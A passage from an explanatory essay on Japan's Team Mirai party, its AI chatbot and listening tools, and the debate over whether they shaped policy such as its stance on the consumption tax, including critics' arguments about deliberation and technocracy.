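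The list is separate from the limits of Claude, the Anthropic model that AI Anno runs on. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests, and Team Mirai has no direct control over that training. The party does control its own code, and a word list there could block the same subjects whichever model it used. A programmer could tell the two apart by asking the same question with the list on and then off. If the answer stayed vague with the list off, the cause would be something else, perhaps Claude or a manifesto that doesn't cover the subject.

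Blocked terms could also lead to fewer suggestions on the subjects the party has avoided, because a voter who is brushed off has less reason to propose a change.

The party deserves some credit for publishing the code, which is the only reason outsiders found the list. But the published code does not prove that the party runs the same version on its own servers. To check, someone would have to enter the blocked terms into the live chatbot and see how it replies.

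## What supporters and critics argue

Sanders and Schneier make the most ambitious claim for Team Mirai's methods, calling the AI interview "a deliberative reasoning process that scales" and contrasting it with the polls that politicians use to plan short-term tactics. Voters learn how their views compare with the party's platform and can later see whether the party adopted them.

The interviews go deeper than a poll, but the only other participant is an LLM, whereas deliberation usually means that people exchange reasons with one another and sometimes change their minds. In its 2025 manifesto, the party divided policymaking into collecting opinions, deliberating and choosing policies, and treated AI interviews as a way of collecting opinions. Deliberation was supposed to happen in open online discussions with an AI facilitator. The closest equivalent that year was the dispute over suggestion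 6335, which had no facilitator.

Audrey Tang's praise is less accurate. Tang has said that anybody could call AI Anno during the 2024 campaign and "update his platform in real time". Callers could ask questions, but proposed changes to the manifesto went through GitHub, and Anno decided which to accept. Even the RSV proposal, which he adopted within a day, needed his approval. Anno's arrangement is also easier to defend than the one Tang describes. If callers could rewrite the platform themselves, a single caller could change it for every voter just before polling day.

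Several of these admirers have a stake in Anno's success. Tang says Anno read *Plurality* and decided to apply its ideas to Japanese politics. Nishio, another contributor to the book, has worked for the party. Schneier and Sanders use Anno as an example in their book *Rewiring Democracy*, though they did not design the tools. Even so, their articles contain many of the figures a critic would need.

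Waseda University's Democracy Creation Research Institute, which seems more detached, rated Team Mirai's 2025 manifesto the highest of any party's, according to Schneier and Sanders. The criteria included clarity, consistency, specificity and civic participation. A party could score well on clarity, consistency and specificity without consulting the public, so the rating is mainly evidence that Team Mirai wrote a good manifesto.

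### Did listening shape the tax policy?

The February 2026 election is a useful test of how much the tools affect policy. While the major parties promised to cut the consumption tax, Team Mirai proposed keeping it and offering tax relief for parents and lower social insurance contributions. Sanders and Schneier write that the party "maintained" its position after considering feedback from its chatbot, which included dozens of suggestions on the subject. *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, a 2026 essay by HennyGe Wichers for Noema magazine, credits the chatbot with helping the party find voters whom conventional politics did not represent.

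The main parts of the policy predated that feedback. Team Mirai had already promised tax cuts for families with children and lower social insurance contributions in the official bulletin for the July 2025 election. The economic section of its 2025 manifesto estimated that the tax cuts would cost about 3 trillion yen a year and the lower contributions about 7 trillion. The section does not mention the consumption tax, so it doesn't prove that the party had already decided to keep it. But the party was planning about 10 trillion yen a year in other relief, which gave it a strong reason not to give up several trillion more in revenue.

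The public had earlier sent in thousands of suggestions for the 2025 manifesto. Some may have influenced the tax policy, but neither Wichers nor Sanders and Schneier identify one that led to it.

Two economists at the Daiwa Institute of Research had reached a similar conclusion without using a chatbot. 神田 and 山口 (2026), in *「飲食料品の消費税ゼロ」「消費税一律 5％」の費用対効果と必要性*, estimated that removing the tax on food would save each household 88,000 yen a year but add only about 0.3 trillion yen to GDP. More of the money would go to households that needed it less. The economists recommended refundable tax credits, which pay cash to people who owe too little tax to benefit from an ordinary credit. Team Mirai had favoured such credits in its 2025 manifesto.

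The party also relied on experts when it defended the policy after the election. In June 2026 it submitted *消費税減税に代わる「所得連動型給付」の提案* to a cross-party council considering a two-year suspension of the tax on food. The party argued that suppliers and shops might absorb 1.3 trillion of the 4.6 trillion yen the suspension would cost. It proposed instead to give people on low incomes up to 60,000 yen each, with the amount falling gradually to zero at an income of 5.4 million yen, and to add 24,000 yen a year for each child. It cited hearings with experts and industry groups, official statistics and its own estimates, but no suggestions from its chatbot. A submission to a policy council would be expected to cite experts, so this is only weak evidence of how the party first reached its view.

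The feedback could not have settled the question. According to Wichers, voters wanted immediate relief from rising prices, and a significant minority doubted the tax cut. Team Mirai sided with the minority, which is consistent with Anno's statement that he doesn't use the tools to count votes. But a party with more than 6,000 suggestions can find some support for almost any position. The feedback may have reassured Anno that enough voters shared his doubts, but that would make it similar to the tactical polling that Sanders and Schneier contrast it with.

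A position that the party changed after hearing from people would be better evidence of influence. Anno came closer to giving such evidence in an email interview, *허프 인터뷰* (HuffPost Korea, 2026). He said that opinions submitted through Mirai Gikai, which now accepts comments on bills, had led to questions in the Diet, answers from the government and movement on policy, but he did not name the policy.

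### Why better listening may not be enough

Although Wichers praises the party, most of her essay is a warning. She begins with what she calls the listening assumption, the belief that political disagreements would be easier to resolve if institutions could hear what citizens really think. Her first objection is that somebody has to decide what gets heard. France's Great National Debate of 2019 drew 1.9 million online contributions, but the website mostly gathered views. The smaller assemblies came closer to discussion. Polis, a program that vTaiwan used, highlights statements with support across opposing groups, so more divisive statements receive less attention.

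Wichers then draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values conflict permanently. For example, more security can mean less freedom, no matter how carefully a government listens. On this view, democracy cannot remove such conflicts and has to manage them openly. People who lose a vote keep their rights and can try to reverse the decision later.

Wichers argues that an AI system must optimise for something, and that whoever chooses the goal makes a political choice before anyone uses the system. Her main example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on more than 5,700 people. It combines a group's views into a statement that its members can endorse. Participants preferred its statements to those written by humans, and group members' views moved closer together. Wichers objects that the designers treated agreement as success from the start, so participants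 never got to decide whether it should be the aim.

She does not think publishing the code solves the problem. People may be able to read a system's code, and even modify a copy, without having any democratic way to overturn the choices in it. For example, outsiders could find the list of blocked terms in AI Anno's code, but only the party could remove it from the live chatbot.

Even so, Wichers concludes that Team Mirai's tools mostly pass her test. They gathered questions and suggestions but were not meant to produce agreement, and the party still had to choose which concerns to represent. Voters could then judge those choices in elections.

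Wichers overstates her case against optimisation when she calls the problem "categorical" and denies that better goals could solve it. She also recommends using AI to map disagreements, but a system that does this has a goal too. Who chooses the goal and whether the people affected can change it matter more.

Her verdict on Team Mirai may also be too generous, because voters can punish a party for its decisions but not easily for failing to hear an opinion. Kouchou AI's overview in Hiroshima left out the largest group of opinions, even though the tool was not designed to produce consensus. A voter who liked the party's tax policy but thought its interviews were slanted also could not express both views with one vote.

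In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of *Rewiring Democracy* for *Nature*, the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks (2025) challenges the theory behind much of the praise, though she does not discuss Team Mirai. Schneier and Sanders describe democracy in the book as "an information system for turning individual preferences into group policy decisions". Eubanks responds that people form their preferences partly by taking part in politics, and that officials change policies as they carry them out. She adds that the book's list of democracy's purposes omits preventing tyranny and protecting minority rights. She also warns that statistical models work best for typical people and badly for unusual cases.

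Her criticism applies to nishio's description of elections as a crude kind of summary, which assumes that people already have opinions and that these only need to be collected better. It applies less well to the party's chatbot, because the woman in Sendai worked out what she wanted while talking to it. But she didn't talk with anyone who saw the matter differently, such as a clerk worried about relatives filing fraudulent forms.

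The quoted definition doesn't support Eubanks's claim that the premise assumes disagreements will dissolve once everyone has good information. A majority vote also turns preferences into a decision, even though the losers may remain as opposed as before.

### Is Team Mirai technocratic?

The Japan Times's label could refer to the people who run Team Mirai or to how the party treats political choices. Some evidence supports each reading.

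The party's candidates have come from a fairly narrow group. The July 2025 bulletin listed Anno, a University of Tokyo graduate, and two men with postgraduate degrees from Keio University and the University of Tokyo. They had worked in consulting, at an AI start-up and on self-driving vehicles. HuffPost Korea describes the party's 2026 candidates as engineers, entrepreneurs and other professionals from outside politics, with an average age of 39.5. Technical knowledge is useful in a parliament that has to regulate AI. But people with similar backgrounds may overlook the same problems, and in Team Mirai they also build the tools and read the summaries.

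The party's language often makes politics sound like engineering. In its 2025 manifesto, it promised to speak with data and facts instead of emotion, and HuffPost Korea quotes "technology instead of ideology" as one of its 2026 messages. *Debugging democracy* (2026), a profile of Anno, describes his hope of bringing an engineering mindset to government. It also mentions his prizewinning story about a figure skater who uses software-development methods and AI to perform better. Unlike skaters, who agree that they want a higher score, voters disagree about what government should try to improve, and engineering can't settle that disagreement.

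The 2025 manifesto also proposed an experiment with prediction markets, in which people would bet on a policy's effects, such as how many more births a tax cut for parents would bring. The party expected the market to give nonpartisan estimates because accurate forecasters would make money and poor ones would lose it. A market might well forecast births better than a partisan think tank, but the Diet would still have to decide whether the extra births were worth 3 trillion yen a year and whether raising the birth rate was the right aim.

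The party's June 2026 paper has a similar problem. It calls the food tax cut regressive because richer households spend more on food and would save more yen. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, so the cut would help them more relative to their income. The party's cash payments would probably still do more for poorer people at the same cost. However, the paper presents its claim that the tax cut is regressive as a technical finding, when it depends on how one chooses to measure fairness.

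Anno's claim to stand outside left and right has some basis. Schneier and Sanders quote the political scientist Endo Masahisa, who has written that young Japanese voters see politics mainly as a struggle between reform and the status quo. But reforms have winners and losers, and Team Mirai wants to move costs from workers' social insurance contributions to people of all ages. Its 2026 manifesto proposes that patients of every age pay a standard 30% of their medical costs, with help for those on low incomes. Many older patients currently pay less. There are good arguments for the change, but it takes a side on who should pay for the welfare state.

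Anno also objects that a consumption tax cut would leave future generations to pay for it. Yet the party's 2025 economic plan would have initially used government bonds to fund lower social insurance contributions and tax cuts for parents, balancing the cost over about ten years. He may believe his plan would produce more growth, but voters can reasonably disagree about which borrowing is worthwhile.

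The party has replied to such worries by stating in its manifesto that AI is a tool and that humans should make the final political decisions. Anno himself takes responsibility for the manifesto. The party's reply is a good answer to people who fear rule by machines, but it is less reassuring to those who fear rule by experts, since the humans making the decisions are Anno and his colleagues. But they have to win elections, unlike technocrats in the strict sense.

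The party also says it wants a Japan in which technology leaves no one behind. In its manifesto, it notes that people in need often miss out on public support because they have to know about it and apply, so it proposes that the government offer them help directly. The same reasoning counts against the party's own listening tools, which depend on people coming forward.

### Free tools for rival parties

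Anno's most original reply is the idea of a "utility party", which builds free, open-source tools and helps other institutions use them. If rivals have the same software, Team Mirai's technical skill gives it less of an advantage. Anno told HuffPost Korea that winning seats was only a means, and that the greatest success would be for other parties and local governments to use his party's systems and make better decisions.

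Some have started to do so. The Democratic Party for the People has its own Action Board, Hiroshima Prefecture has tried Kouchou AI, and the Komeito party has adopted Team Mirai's AI fact checker to deal with false claims on social media. In early 2026, Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had agreed to start using Mirai Gikai and Marumie, which shows how a party spends its money.

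These adoptions are good evidence that other organisations find the software useful. They are weaker evidence that rival parties want to make policy by broad listening, because most of the tools organise volunteers, check claims or present information. Kouchou AI is designed for broad listening, but its documented user here is a prefecture rather than a party.

The comparison with a utility is also imperfect, because Anno competes in elections against the parties that would use his software. A party might hesitate to rely on an opponent for its bill summaries. Open-source code reduces the problem, because the party can run and change its own copy without asking Anno.

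### The lesson from Taiwan

Anno concluded from Taiwan's experience that participation tools must work without a charismatic leader or human facilitators. Such tools also suit his party's budget, because a small party could hardly pay people to conduct 8,000 hours of interviews.

One objection is that good facilitators do more than ask questions. They notice who has not spoken and can calm an argument before it drives people away. An AI might learn to do some of this within a conversation, but it can't notice people who never open the app. Eubanks argues that the slow, demanding work of dealing with other people is part of what makes politics valuable. If she is right, a fully automated process loses some of that value even when its summaries are accurate.

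Automation also does little to make the process independent of its leader. In its 2025 manifesto, Team Mirai explained that the government must formally respond to any proposal on Join that gains 5,000 supporters within 60 days. This duty applies regardless of who the minister is. Since 2015, about 350 of some 10,000 proposals had passed the threshold, and about 170 had influenced policy. Team Mirai accepted a similar share of the suggestions for its own manifesto but does not appear to have a comparable duty to respond. If Anno or a successor lost interest, the party could keep collecting suggestions through its chatbot without having to answer them.

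One person can currently post many opinions on Mirai Gikai. Anno told HuffPost Korea that the party plans to address this by linking the site to My Number, Japan's national identity-number system. This would make it much harder for one person to pose as hundreds, or for people abroad to take part unnoticed, as some critics online have feared. It would not stop an organised group of real people from all sending the same opinion. It might also encourage politicians to treat the verified opinions as votes, even though they would still come only from people who chose to take part.
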